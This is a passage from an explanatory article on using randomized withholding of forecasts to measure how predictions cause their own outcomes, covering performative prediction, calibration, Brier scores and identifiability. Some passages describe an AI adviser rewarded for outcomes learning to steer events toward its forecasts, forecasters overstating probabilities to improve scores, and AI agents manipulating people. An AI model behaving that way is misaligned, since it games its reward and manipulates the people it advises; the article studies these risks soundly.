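# Randomized withholding of predictions to measure how far forecasts cause their own outcomes

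## How a forecast can bring about the outcome it predicts

Randomized withholding is an experimental method for measuring how much a prediction causes the outcome it predicts. A forecaster makes a prediction for every case, a random draw decides which predictions anyone gets to see, and the experimenter compares outcomes between the cases with revealed predictions and those with withheld ones. The method is useful wherever people judge a forecaster by results, because a good record may reflect foresight, influence over events, or both.

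*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that uses a statistical model to predict which borrowers will default. The bank charges higher interest to those with a high predicted risk, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose the model gives a group of borrowers a 20% chance of default, when only 12% would default at the ordinary interest rate, and 20% default at the higher rate the bank charges them. The forecast looks perfectly accurate, but without the model there would have been eight fewer defaults per hundred loans.

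Medical warnings tend to make the outcome they predict less likely. A doctor who sees that a patient has a 20% risk of a heart attack may prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs, and the rate among such patients may fall to, say, 14%. The forecast then looks too high, although it was right about the risk without the drugs. Some American school districts likewise predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that staff can help them and prove the prediction wrong.

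A prediction is self-fulfilling when showing it moves the outcome towards the predicted value, and self-defeating when it moves the outcome away. A prediction's causal effect on its own outcome is called a performative effect. Recommendations can have such effects too, and they count as predictions here when they include a checkable claim, as in "take this road and you will arrive by six".

A forecast has a performative effect only through people who learn of it, so whoever plans an experiment has to identify those people and keep the withheld predictions from them. Sometimes this is the person concerned, such as a student who expects to fail an examination, worries instead of studying, and fails. Often it is a professional who makes a decision based on the forecast, like the loan officer or the doctor. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, discuss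 a stark example in which doctors predict that a patient in a coma will do badly and withdraw life support because of the prediction, and the patient dies. Third parties can also react, as when traders buy a share because a model predicts that its price will rise. One forecast can affect the outcome in several of these ways at once, sometimes in opposite directions. The bank's forecast makes default more likely by raising the interest rate, but a borrower who hears of it may put their finances in order, which makes default less likely.

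Social scientists have argued about such effects for almost a century. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern held that economic forecasting was impossible using economics and statistics alone, because people would react to any authoritative forecast in ways that made it wrong. The sociologist Robert Merton (1948) named the opposite case in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* and illustrated it with a solvent bank that fails because its depositors believe a rumour of insolvency. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, replied formally to Morgenstern, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in their survey *Performative Prediction* (2023). Suppose that publishing a prediction ŷ between 0 and 1 leads to an outcome R(ŷ), also between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, its graph must meet the diagonal, so R(y*) = y* for at least one value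 y*. A forecaster who publishes y* will be right even after the forecast has influenced the outcome. Machine learning took up the subject much later, when Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) dropped the field's usual assumption that a model's predictions do not affect the data it is later applied to, in *Performative Prediction*, a paper whose title became the name of a research area.

### Why a good record is weak evidence of foresight

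The 1954 result was good news for economists who wanted to publish forecasts, but it makes forecasters harder to judge, because a forecast can change an outcome greatly and still match it exactly. Merton had already seen this danger. He wrote that the prophet will point to the course of events as proof of having been right all along.

How much of a problem this is depends partly on how we define accuracy. A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events to which they give probability v happen a fraction v of the time. For example, one in five of the loans given a 20% chance of default should default. The *Brier score* is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

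Using the bank's forecasts improved their calibration but worsened their Brier score. If the forecast is p and the event happens at rate q, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where the first term is the calibration error and the second is the uncertainty left in the outcome. With the forecast in use, p and q are both 0.20 and the score is 0.16. Had the bank never looked at the forecast, q would have been 0.12 and the score 0.0064 + 0.1056 = 0.112. The score is worse with the forecast in use because defaults at a 20% rate are harder to predict than defaults at 12%. The bank cannot tell from either measure that it caused eight of the defaults.

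*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that even a stricter test of calibration, applied separately to many kinds of case, can fail to expose the influence. As long as outcomes stay within bounds, a forecaster can find predictions that pass such tests no matter how outcomes respond to them. An observer with only the resulting data might then conclude that the forecasts had no influence at all.

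A small example in the same paper shows what happens when a forecaster aims for a good Brier score instead. The event occurs with probability p + 0.01 if the announced forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher, so its probability is always within 0.01 of the forecast. A forecaster who alternates at random between 0.5 and a number slightly above it is very nearly calibrated but scores about 0.25, the worst result available. A forecaster who always announces 0 lowers the event's probability to 0.01 and scores 0.01. Always announcing 1 raises the probability to 0.99 and earns the same score. Nothing else in the example favours 0 over 1, so these excellent scores come entirely from the forecast's influence on the event.

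When a forecast can influence its own outcome, its success is harder to interpret as support for the theory behind it. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, imagines three voters, A, B and C, who each toss a coin to choose between two candidates, X and Y. An analyst believes that A will vote for X and so predicts that X will win. If the analyst keeps quiet, X wins with probability 3/4 when the belief is true and 1/4 when it is false, so a win for X favours the belief by three to one. If the analyst persuades B to vote for X by announcing the prediction, the probabilities become 1 and 1/2, and a win favours the belief by only two to one. Other reactions to the announcement can make the win stronger evidence for the belief, or even evidence against it. If the announcement alone settles the result, the win is no evidence either way. An observer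 therefore needs to know how the voters reacted before using the win as evidence about the belief.

### An accurate model that harms patients

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, *Patterns*, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients. Because the treatment has side effects, experts advise the centre to use less of it. The centre decides to keep it for the patients likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model gives them a lower chance of survival and they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, and in the formal version of the example the slow-growing ones do not respond at all.

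Some invented survival rates, with equal numbers of patients in each group, make the consequences easier to see:

| Tumour | Forecast of six-month survival | Survival when everyone got radiotherapy | Survival when the forecast decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Fast-growing | 50% | 50% | 30% |

Twenty more of every hundred patients with fast-growing tumours now die within six months, and the only benefit to any patient is avoiding side effects. Yet the model appears to have improved. A medical model's ability to tell patients apart is usually measured by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Here the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because withdrawing an effective treatment has widened the gap in death rates between the groups. In simulations with treatment effects of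 ordinary size, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1.

The paper calls a model self-fulfilling if its AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, does not fall after deployment. In this example, the gap between the two groups widened in the predicted direction, but the predicted figure of 50% became wrong. Checking calibration would therefore have alerted the centre. For a simple setting with two groups of patients and a past policy of treating everyone or no one, the paper proves that a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if it changed no treatment or changed treatment only where treatment made no difference to the outcome.

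This warning is ambiguous, however, because survival would also fall below the forecast if sicker patients had started to arrive. Retraining the model on recent data, the standard response to drift, would make matters worse here. The new model would predict 70% and 30%, the centre would go on treating the same patients, and both calibration and AUC would look good. The later data would not show that half of the fast-growing group used to survive. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar problem for ECMO, in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. If a model excludes patients with a predicted survival below 10%, none of them receives ECMO, so later improvements in the technique that might have saved them go unnoticed.

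The opposite error is also possible. A model that directs an effective treatment to high-risk patients brings their outcomes closer to everyone else's, so the model's AUC falls, and a hospital that monitors only accuracy may withdraw a model that was saving lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses on predictive performance, which cannot show whether a model helps or harms patients. They would prefer a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

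### What random assignment makes visible

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, distinguishes foresight from influence by considering what would have happened if the expectation had been different. Suppose a teacher expects a pupil to do well, and the pupil does. If the pupil would have done equally well under a teacher who expected little, the expectation only reflected the pupil's ability; otherwise, it helped to produce the result. Teacher and pupil usually assume that the expectation only reflected ability, and they can't tell the two cases apart from what they observe.

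Statisticians express this with *potential outcomes*. For each case, let Y(1) be the outcome if the forecaster shows the prediction, and Y(0) the outcome if the forecaster withholds it. The effect of showing the prediction is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this difference for any case, however many cases they study, because each case yields only one of the two outcomes. If a loan officer saw the forecast for a loan, for example, nobody knows what the borrower would have done had the officer not seen it.

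*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes *transformative* prophecies, which change the outcome, from *operative* ones, which change only how it comes about. When a coma patient dies as predicted after doctors withdraw life support, the prophecy could be either kind. The patient might have lived with continued support, or may have been certain to die anyway, in which case Y(1) and Y(0) are the same and the prediction had no effect on survival. The hospital's records look identical in both cases, so telling them apart would require the missing outcome.

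The average of Y(1) − Y(0) over many cases is a different matter, and an experiment can estimate it. Comparing loans where an officer happened to consult the forecast with loans where no one did will usually fail, since officers are likelier to look when an applicant already worries them, and worrying applicants default more often whatever the officer reads. Random assignment removes this difference. Let Z be the result of a coin toss for each loan, with Z = 1 for the shown arm, where the officer sees the prediction, and Z = 0 for the withheld arm, where the officer does not. The toss has no connection with the borrower's income, honesty or luck, nor therefore with Y(1) and Y(0). It follows that

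E[Y | Z = 1] = E[Y(1)] and E[Y | Z = 0] = E[Y(0)],

where E stands for the average over the whole population of loans. Each arm supplies the average that is missing from the other, and subtracting one from the other gives the average effect. If the bank in the opening example randomized 1,000 loans with a forecast of 20%, it could expect about 100 defaults among the 500 in the shown arm and 60 among the 500 in the withheld arm. The difference of eight percentage points is the harm that its books had concealed.

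The bank can also use the withheld arm to test the model's accuracy if it computes and records forecasts for those loans. Each is a *silent prediction*, which cannot have influenced the outcome because nobody who could act on it has seen it. In this example, the model would forecast a 20% default rate for these loans but only 12% would default, so the model would look perfect in the other arm but have mediocre accuracy in this one. The difference in accuracy between the arms, called the accuracy gap, is separate from the difference in outcomes, and the two can point in different directions.

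Researchers applied the same logic to beliefs long before anyone applied it to software. In pain research, as Biggs explains, staff can give a painkiller openly to one group of patients and covertly, through an intravenous drip, to another. The drug is the same, so any difference in pain comes from knowing it was given. In a well-known 1968 school experiment, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson picked pupils at random, told their teachers these pupils had unusual potential, and compared them with their classmates at the end of the year.

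Randomization recovers the average effect of showing a prediction, but that average may hide opposite effects. Some borrowers may default because of the higher rate while others become more careful out of fear, and no experiment of this kind can identify which borrowers reacted in which way. The argument also assumes that showing a prediction in one case does not affect the outcomes of other cases. This is plausible for most loans but false for traffic forecasts, since drivers who see the forecast change the traffic for those who do not.

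The distinction matters for training AI systems as well as for evaluating them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a deployed model's error into its error on the world before deployment and the change in error caused by the model's effect on the world. A model can therefore score well by learning how things are or by steering them towards what it predicts. An AI adviser rewarded whenever events match its advice is rewarded in both cases. Suppose it tells a manager that a new employee will leave within a year, the manager stops training that employee, and the employee leaves. The adviser gets the same reward as it would for judging the employee accurately, and further training on such rewards strengthens whichever behaviour produced them. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* raises this concern about systems that learn from the outcomes of their own decisions. Once doctors stop a treatment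 that the system has called futile, the patient's death enters the data as confirmation. The paper suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions have influenced, which requires a way to identify those outcomes.

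## Deciding which effect to measure

A hospital that tests a risk model usually wants to know whether patients do better when doctors see its predictions. A company that trains an AI adviser may want to know how much of the adviser's success comes from foresight. Both can run the same withholding experiment, but they need to calculate different quantities from the results. Finding out what would happen if the forecaster announced a different number requires a different experiment. Researchers have to choose which effect to measure before they collect data, because these effects can differ in size and even in sign.

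The definitions below all assume that a prediction affects only the case it is about, a condition that Kehrenberg and colleagues call outcome performativity.

### The issuing effect

The issuing effect is the average difference in outcome between showing and withholding the prediction, E[Y(1) − Y(0)]. It is the effect to measure when deciding whether to show predictions at all. For the bank in the previous section, it is eight extra defaults per hundred loans. The hospital would calculate it by comparing death rates between the two arms, without using the model's accuracy.

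*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) calls this quantity the "deployment effect" and defines a separate "retraining effect" for replacing one version of a model with another. A simulation in the paper shows why the distinction matters. Staff act whenever the predicted risk exceeds one half, and their action prevents the bad outcome, so introducing the model lowers the rate of bad outcomes by 47 percentage points. A second version, trained on data collected while the first was in use, predicts low risk for the formerly high-risk cases. Staff stop acting on them, and the rate goes back up by 47 points, which an experiment on the first version alone would not have shown.

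Opposite reactions to high and low forecasts can cancel in this average, so experimenters should also calculate it separately for each. The effect may also change with repeated use. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) therefore separates immediate effects from those of habit and changing skill.

### The value effect

The value effect is the change in outcome caused by showing one predicted value instead of another for the same case. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, write the average outcome for cases with features x as

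E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

where Ŷ is the prediction and "do" means that someone sets it to ŷ instead of leaving it to the model. The value effect of announcing 20% instead of 10% is this expression at ŷ = 0.2 minus the same expression at ŷ = 0.1. The bank cannot find it by comparing loans that the model rated at 20% with loans that it rated at 10%, because those borrowers differ in other ways.

The value effect matters most when a forecaster has some choice about what to announce. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an AI system how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how much money the startup raises and how hard everyone works. Her chance of success becomes 10% if the system announces 10%, and 90% if it announces 90%. The value effect of announcing 90% rather than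 10% is therefore 80 percentage points. Either forecast would be perfectly calibrated, so checking the system's calibration would not reveal that its choice of number had largely determined the startup's chance of success.

In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose measuring how predictions affect outcomes by giving each case a "yes" or "no" prediction at random and testing whether outcomes differ between the two groups. The test assumes that the effect is similar in all kinds of cases, since opposite effects could cancel out.

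It would also miss any effect that "yes" and "no" share. Suppose that borrowers become more careful after receiving any letter about their credit risk, whatever number it contains. The two groups would then default equally often, so the value effect would be zero. Only a comparison with borrowers who received no letter would reveal the letter's effect.

An experiment that withholds predictions cannot establish what effect a different prediction would have had, because each case in the shown arm receives only the value the forecaster produced. To measure that effect, the experimenter would have to alter some of the predictions.

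### The accuracy gap

The accuracy gap is accuracy in the shown arm minus accuracy in the withheld arm. It measures how far a good record depends on people having seen the predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which cannot affect events, from public ones, which can. The accuracy gap compares the same forecaster's accuracy on both kinds. The forecaster must work the same way in both arms, and the simplest safeguard is to record every prediction before the random draw.

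Since a lower Brier score is better, the gap on this measure is the withheld arm's score minus the shown arm's score. A short derivation connects it to the outcomes. Let P be the forecast probability and Y the outcome, again 1 or 0. Because Y² = Y,

(P − Y)² = P² + (1 − 2P)Y.

The forecast P is the same number whether or not anyone sees it, so P² cancels when we subtract the score with the forecast shown from the score with it withheld:

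(P − Y(0))² − (P − Y(1))² = (2P − 1)(Y(1) − Y(0)).

Averaging over all cases gives

Brier score (withheld) − Brier score (shown) = E[(2P − 1)(Y(1) − Y(0))].

The experimenter can estimate the left-hand side from the two arms.

Showing forecasts improves the Brier score when it makes events more likely in cases forecast above 50%, or less likely in cases forecast below 50%. The factor 2P − 1 gives more weight to changes in outcome when the forecast is further from 50%. Preventing an event forecast at 10% improves that case's score by 0.8, while preventing one forecast at 45% improves it by only 0.1. At 50%, changing the outcome doesn't affect the score.

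At the bank, the forecast was 0.20 and showing it raised the default rate by 0.08, so the formula gives −0.6 × 0.08 = −0.048. This matches the size of the change in the Brier score, from 0.112 to 0.16.

The same formula covers the accuracy of yes-or-no forecasts. If "yes" counts as P = 1 and "no" as P = 0, then (P − Y)² is 1 for a wrong forecast and 0 for a right one, so the Brier score is the error rate. The withheld arm's error rate minus the shown arm's therefore equals the shown arm's accuracy minus the withheld arm's. Since 2P − 1 is 1 for every "yes" and −1 for every "no", this gap is the average movement of outcomes towards the forecast.

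We can also rewrite the formula to see how the gap relates to the issuing effect:

E[(2P − 1)(Y(1) − Y(0))] = (2E[P] − 1) × issuing effect + 2 Cov(P, Y(1) − Y(0)).

The covariance, Cov, is positive when showing the forecast raises the outcome more in cases with higher forecasts. If forecasts average 50%, the first term is zero, and the issuing effect can take any value without changing the gap. Suppose half the forecasts are "yes", half are "no", and showing them makes the event ten percentage points more likely in every case. The "yes" forecasts become ten points more accurate and the "no" forecasts ten points less accurate, so the accuracy gap is zero even though the issuing effect is ten points.

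### An example with 10,000 forecasts

The reverse can also happen. Imagine an adviser that predicts whether each of 10,000 students will complete an online course. Half the predictions are "yes" and half are "no", and the experimenter shows a random half of each kind to the students they are about.

| Prediction | Arm | Students | Completed the course | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
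| Yes | Shown | 2,500 | 2,000 (80%) | 2,000 |
| No | Shown | 2,500 | 500 (20%) | 2,000 |
| Yes | Withheld | 2,500 | 1,500 (60%) | 1,500 |
| No | Withheld | 2,500 | 1,000 (40%) | 1,500 |

In each arm, 2,500 of the 5,000 students complete the course, so the issuing effect is zero, and a college that compared only overall completion rates would miss the effect of the advice. The adviser correctly predicts the outcome for 80% of the students who read its predictions and only 60% of those who do not, a difference far larger than the sampling error of about one percentage point. The formula also gives 0.20, the average of 1 × 0.20 for half the cases and −1 × −0.20 for the other half.

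Guessing by coin toss would be right half the time. When students see the predictions, the adviser is right 80% of the time, which is 30 percentage points better than chance. Of those points, 10 come from foresight and 20 from influence. A college that had only the adviser's ordinary record might credit all of the 80% to foresight.

This division, unlike the accuracy gap itself, depends on using 50% as the chance level, which is reasonable here because half the students in each arm complete the course. If only 10% completed it, a forecaster who always answered "no" would be right 90% of the time, and an accuracy of 92% would be unimpressive. If showing predictions changes the overall completion rate, the two arms may also need different chance levels.

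The 20 points are also a net figure. Showing the predictions must have caused at least 20% of students to do what the adviser predicted. The share could be as high as 40% if another 20% did the opposite in response, perhaps out of defiance. The experiment cannot narrow this range. It also cannot measure the value effect, because no student with a "yes" prediction was shown a "no".

### Why calibration needs its own comparison

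If yes-or-no predictions are more accurate when shown than when withheld, showing them was self-fulfilling on average. This doesn't hold for probability forecasts, because the Brier score improves when the event's frequency moves towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer to the forecast, while a self-fulfilling forecast moves the frequency towards the forecast itself.

Suppose that a model gives a group of hospital patients a 30% risk of falling, and that 30% do fall when the staff never see the forecast. When they do see it, they take precautions and only 10% fall. Using the breakdown of the Brier score from the previous section, the score in the withheld arm is 0 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. In the shown arm it is (0.3 − 0.1)² + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.13. The score has improved although the forecast is now three times too high, because an event with a 10% rate leaves less uncertainty than one with a 30% rate.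 The bank's forecast had the opposite result:

| | Falls in hospital | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 30% | 20% |
| Actual rate, forecast withheld | 30% | 12% |
| Actual rate, forecast shown | 10% | 20% |
| Brier score, withheld | 0.21 | 0.112 |
| Brier score, shown | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Calibration error, withheld | 0 | 0.0064 |
| Calibration error, shown | 0.04 | 0 |

Brier scores alone could lead an analyst to mistake the hospital's forecast for a self-fulfilling one and the bank's for a self-defeating one. Comparing calibration by arm avoids both errors. For each stated probability, the analyst calculates how often the event happened when people saw the forecast and how often it happened when they did not. The difference is the issuing effect at that probability.

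If the outcome rate always equals the stated probability, both when predictions are issued and when they are withheld, the average effect of issuing them is zero at each probability. This resembles van Amsterdam and colleagues' result on calibration before and after deployment, but random assignment prevents changes in the mix of patients from biasing the comparison.

The conflict between the Brier score and calibration also gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate. The Brier score is a strictly *proper* scoring rule, meaning that if forecasts cannot influence events, only an honest forecast earns the best expected score. This is no longer guaranteed when forecasts can influence events. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that for every such rule there are situations in which only one forecast would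 come true once announced, but a different forecast scores better.

Suppose that announcing a probability p gives the event a probability of 0.56 + 0.2p. Announcing 70% is then exactly right, with an expected Brier score of 0.21. Announcing 77% raises the true probability only to about 71%, but the expected score improves slightly, to 0.207. A forecaster trained to minimize the Brier score would therefore learn to overstate the probability. Checking the calibration of the shown forecasts would reveal this, since events given a 77% chance would happen only about 71% of the time.

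### Forecasts made for the people who read them

Accuracy in the withheld arm is a fair measure of foresight if the forecaster was trying to predict what happens when nobody sees the forecast. Risk warnings are often forecasts of this kind. Boeken and colleagues call a model built for this purpose a baseline predictor and consider it a sensible basis for an alarm, because it identifies the people who would be at high risk without an alarm. The withheld arm confirms that the hospital's forecast of falls was a good baseline prediction.

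Other forecasts describe what will happen if people read them. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) count a forecast as correct if it matches the distribution of outcomes that results from making it. Suppose the adviser knows that an encouraging forecast raises some students' chance of completing the course from 60% to 80%, and therefore tells them 80%. In the withheld arm, only 60% of such students complete it, so the forecast looks 20 points too high, although the adviser made no mistake.

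Heitzig argues that forecasts of what would happen if nobody read them answer the wrong question for anyone who does. Reading such a forecast makes its assumption false, and people consult forecasters because they want the answer to influence them. On this view, some of the part of the accuracy gap counted as influence is also foresight about how people will react.

An experimenter can deal with this by asking for two forecasts for each student: the chance of completing the course if the student sees no forecast, and the chance if the student reads one. For these students, the adviser would answer 60% and 80%. The experimenter shows the 80% forecast to students in the shown arm and scores it there, and scores the 60% forecast in the withheld arm. The 20-point difference is the adviser's estimate of the issuing effect, which the experiment can test.

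Sometimes no forecast can be right once people have read it. In an example from a 2025 paper by Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half. Many cases occur only if there is no distancing, and then they always do, so a high forecast leads to few cases and a low forecast leads to many. Even a forecaster who understands the situation perfectly will do badly. The same forecaster can still predict correctly that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it. If accuracy is poor in the shown arm, an experimenter should check whether any forecast could have been accurate once shown before blaming the forecaster.

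### Influence, useful advice and manipulation

The accuracy gap measures the net influence of predictions on their own accuracy, but people may want an adviser to influence them. In the online course example, showing the predictions led 500 more students in the "yes" group to complete the course and 500 fewer in the "no" group. The completion rates and the accuracy gap are the same whether or not this was good for the students overall. If everyone would benefit from completing the course, the advice held back as many students as it helped. But both groups may have gained if the discouraged students avoided months of work on something that did not suit them.

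To tell these possibilities apart, the college would have to compare the arms, separately for the "yes" and "no" groups, on an outcome that matters to the students, such as their earnings a few years later. The difference between the arms is again an issuing effect, but on something other than the predicted event.

Even the direction of a change in accuracy does not establish whether a model helped or harmed patients. In the radiotherapy example, the model's AUC rose while patients were harmed, because the centre had previously treated everybody. If doctors previously treated nobody and now use a model to reserve a treatment for the patients with the best prospects, a rise in AUC means the model has helped, as van Amsterdam and colleagues show for their two-group setting. To interpret an accuracy gap, an experimenter therefore needs to know what care patients receive when the prediction is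 hidden.

Advice can also be manipulative even when it leaves people better off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. It contrasts this with rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments so that people endorse their new beliefs. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) adds that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny. An adviser might keep a student on the course by explaining truthfully that most people with similar grades pass, or by inventing a penalty for dropping out. Either method could raise the completion rate from 60% to 80%, so the experiment would give the same result for both.

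The wording of the advice may not show whether its influence is legitimate either. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that nudges someone to stand up. The nudge may serve the person's interests if the agent issues it because their vital signs suggest a health risk, but it may be exploitative manipulation if the agent issues it mainly to satisfy an insurer's rules on behaviour. According to the paper, current frameworks do not reliably distinguish the two. A withholding experiment can measure how many more people stand up because of the nudge. Judging whether the influence was legitimate takes other evidence, such as whether the agent's stated reasons were true and whether people would still accept the advice if they knew whose interests it served.

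## When records of past predictions can replace an experiment

A bank that has used a model to predict loan defaults for years has thousands of forecasts with their outcomes. Analysing them costs much less than running an experiment, and no loan officer has to work without a forecast. Whether the records can replace the experiment depends on whether the forecasts' effect on outcomes is *identifiable*, meaning that an unlimited amount of the same kind of data would determine it uniquely. If it is not, collecting more of these records will not help.

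### Why the records of a fixed model are not enough

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues start from a causal diagram with three variables. A borrower's features X, such as income and debts, affect the outcome Y directly. They also determine the prediction Ŷ, which has its own effect on Y:

X → Y and X → Ŷ → Y

The diagram assumes that the forecast does not change the borrower's features, that the model affects borrowers only through its forecasts, and that one borrower's forecast does not affect another's outcome. It also assumes that no unrecorded factor affects both the forecast and the outcome. The aim is to find E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)], the quantity on which the value effect is based. A bank that knew it for every x and ŷ could work out how many borrowers would default under a new model before using it.

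The difficulty is that most models always give the same forecast for the same features. Let x be a borrower's debt burden on a scale from 0 to 1, let p be the forecast, and suppose the true default rate is Y = 0.2x + 0.5p. If the model always forecasts p = x, the bank observes only that Y = 0.7x. Any two weights that add up to 0.7 fit the records perfectly, but they disagree about what would happen if the bank switched to a model that forecasts p = 0.5x. For borrowers with x = 0.8, three of the possible explanations give these default rates:

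| Weight on debt burden | Weight on forecast | Old model (p = 0.8) | New model (p = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 56% | 56% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 56% | 36% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 56% | 28% |

The general proof uses the same idea. Let M(x, ŷ) be the true average outcome and f(x) the model's forecast, and define an alternative function h(x, ŷ) = M(x, f(x)). Since h ignores ŷ, forecasts would have no influence on outcomes if h were the true function. In every recorded case ŷ equals f(x), so M and h agree. They can differ only for borrowers who received some other forecast, and the records contain none.

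Leaving the forecasts out of the analysis does not avoid the problem. Suppose forecasts have an effect of constant strength α, and an analyst uses the old records to predict outcomes from features alone. When a new model replaces the old one, the analyst's mean squared error rises by α² times the average squared difference between the two models' forecasts. For the borrowers in the table, this increase is 0.5² × 0.4² = 0.04, the square of the 20-point gap between 56% and 36%.

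As in the radiotherapy example, retraining can hide the influence. If the bank fits a new model to its records, the forecast becomes 0.7x and the default rate falls to 0.2x + 0.35x = 0.55x. Further retraining brings both down to 0.4x, where the forecast equals the default rate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call such a model performatively stable, meaning that it is the best model for the data its own use produces, so the bank finds no reason in those data to question it.

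The earlier rounds are more informative because borrowers with the same debt burden received different forecasts from different versions. Between the first version and the second, the forecast fell by 0.3x and the default rate fell by 0.15x, which gives the correct weight of 0.5. The comparison is valid only if nothing else that affects defaults, such as unemployment, changed between the two versions.

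### Random noise and output overlap

The bank can remove the ambiguity without waiting for a new version by adding a little random noise to the forecasts it displays. Suppose two groups of borrowers have the same debt burden, x = 0.8, but the noise leads the bank to display 0.75 for one group and 0.85 for the other. Their default rates will be 53.5% and 58.5%. Because the groups differ only by chance in the forecast displayed, the difference in forecasts must have caused the five-point difference in defaults. The weight on the forecast is therefore 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5.

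With unlimited data, any amount of noise is enough, but with limited data, a bank needs more loans when the noise is smaller. The standard error of the estimated weight is about σ/(s√n), where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome for borrowers with the same features and forecast, s is the standard deviation of the noise, and n is the number of loans. For an event that happens about half the time, σ is 0.5. To get a standard error of 0.05, the bank then needs 10,000 loans if s = 0.1 and 40,000 if s = 0.05.

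The range of the noise also limits which new models the bank can assess. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say that a new model has *output overlap* with the old one if, for every kind of case, the old model had some chance of giving any forecast that the new one might give. The old records then identify what would happen under the new model. Some organisations already add noise to published figures to protect privacy. The usual type, Laplace noise, can take any value, so it provides overlap with every model. Noise that never exceeds five percentage points provides overlap only with models whose forecasts stay within five points of the old ones.

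A lender may be unable to add noise to its forecasts. If forecasts determine interest rates, random forecasts lead to random rates, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that regulation prevents lenders from setting rates this way. But the information used to make a forecast sometimes varies by chance already. A student's test score depends partly on luck, so two students of equal ability can receive different forecasts of how they will do at college. An analyst can use this variation to estimate how forecasts affect outcomes, but has to know how much the scores depend on luck and how that luck arises.

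### Complex models and thresholds

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also found two situations in which the records of a fixed model identify the effect without randomness. Both require the features and the forecast to have *separable* effects, meaning that the outcome is a function of the features plus a function of the forecast. Raising the forecast from 10% to 20% then has the same effect on every borrower.

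Past records can be enough when the model is more complex than the direct relation between features and outcome. Suppose the default rate is again 0.2x + 0.5p, but the model forecasts p = x². The bank then observes Y = 0.2x + 0.5x². An analyst who knows that the direct effect of debt burden on defaults is linear can attribute the x² term to the forecasts and recover the weight of 0.5.

However, if debt burden has a curved effect of its own, the same records also fit an explanation in which the forecast has no influence. Without separability, the curve could also arise because the forecast affects heavily indebted borrowers more than others. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues expect modern machine-learning models to be complex enough in most applications to separate the forecast's effect from that of debt burden. But a good model has learned the direct relation closely, so its forecasts may follow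 much the same curve as the outcomes would have followed anyway, which leaves the analyst little basis for separating the two effects.

The other situation arises when forecasts take only a few values, such as "low risk" and "high risk". Suppose the default rate among borrowers with debt burden x is 0.2x, plus 0.3 if the bank labels them high-risk, which it does whenever x is at least 0.5. The default rate then jumps from 10% just below the threshold to 40% just above it. Borrowers in these two groups have nearly the same debt burden, so the label must have caused the jump, assuming the direct effect of debt burden doesn't also jump at that point.

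If separability holds, the 30-point effect applies to all borrowers. Otherwise, the analyst learns only the effect on borrowers near x = 0.5. The label might add just ten points for someone at x = 0.9, and the analyst couldn't learn this from the records, because every borrower at x = 0.9 received the same label.

### Simulated influence in census data

To find out how well this works, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues took the features of about 196,000 Californians from 2018 census data and generated incomes with a formula that gave an income forecast a chosen amount of influence. They fitted an analysis to records made under one forecasting model, then tested it on outcomes under a very different model.

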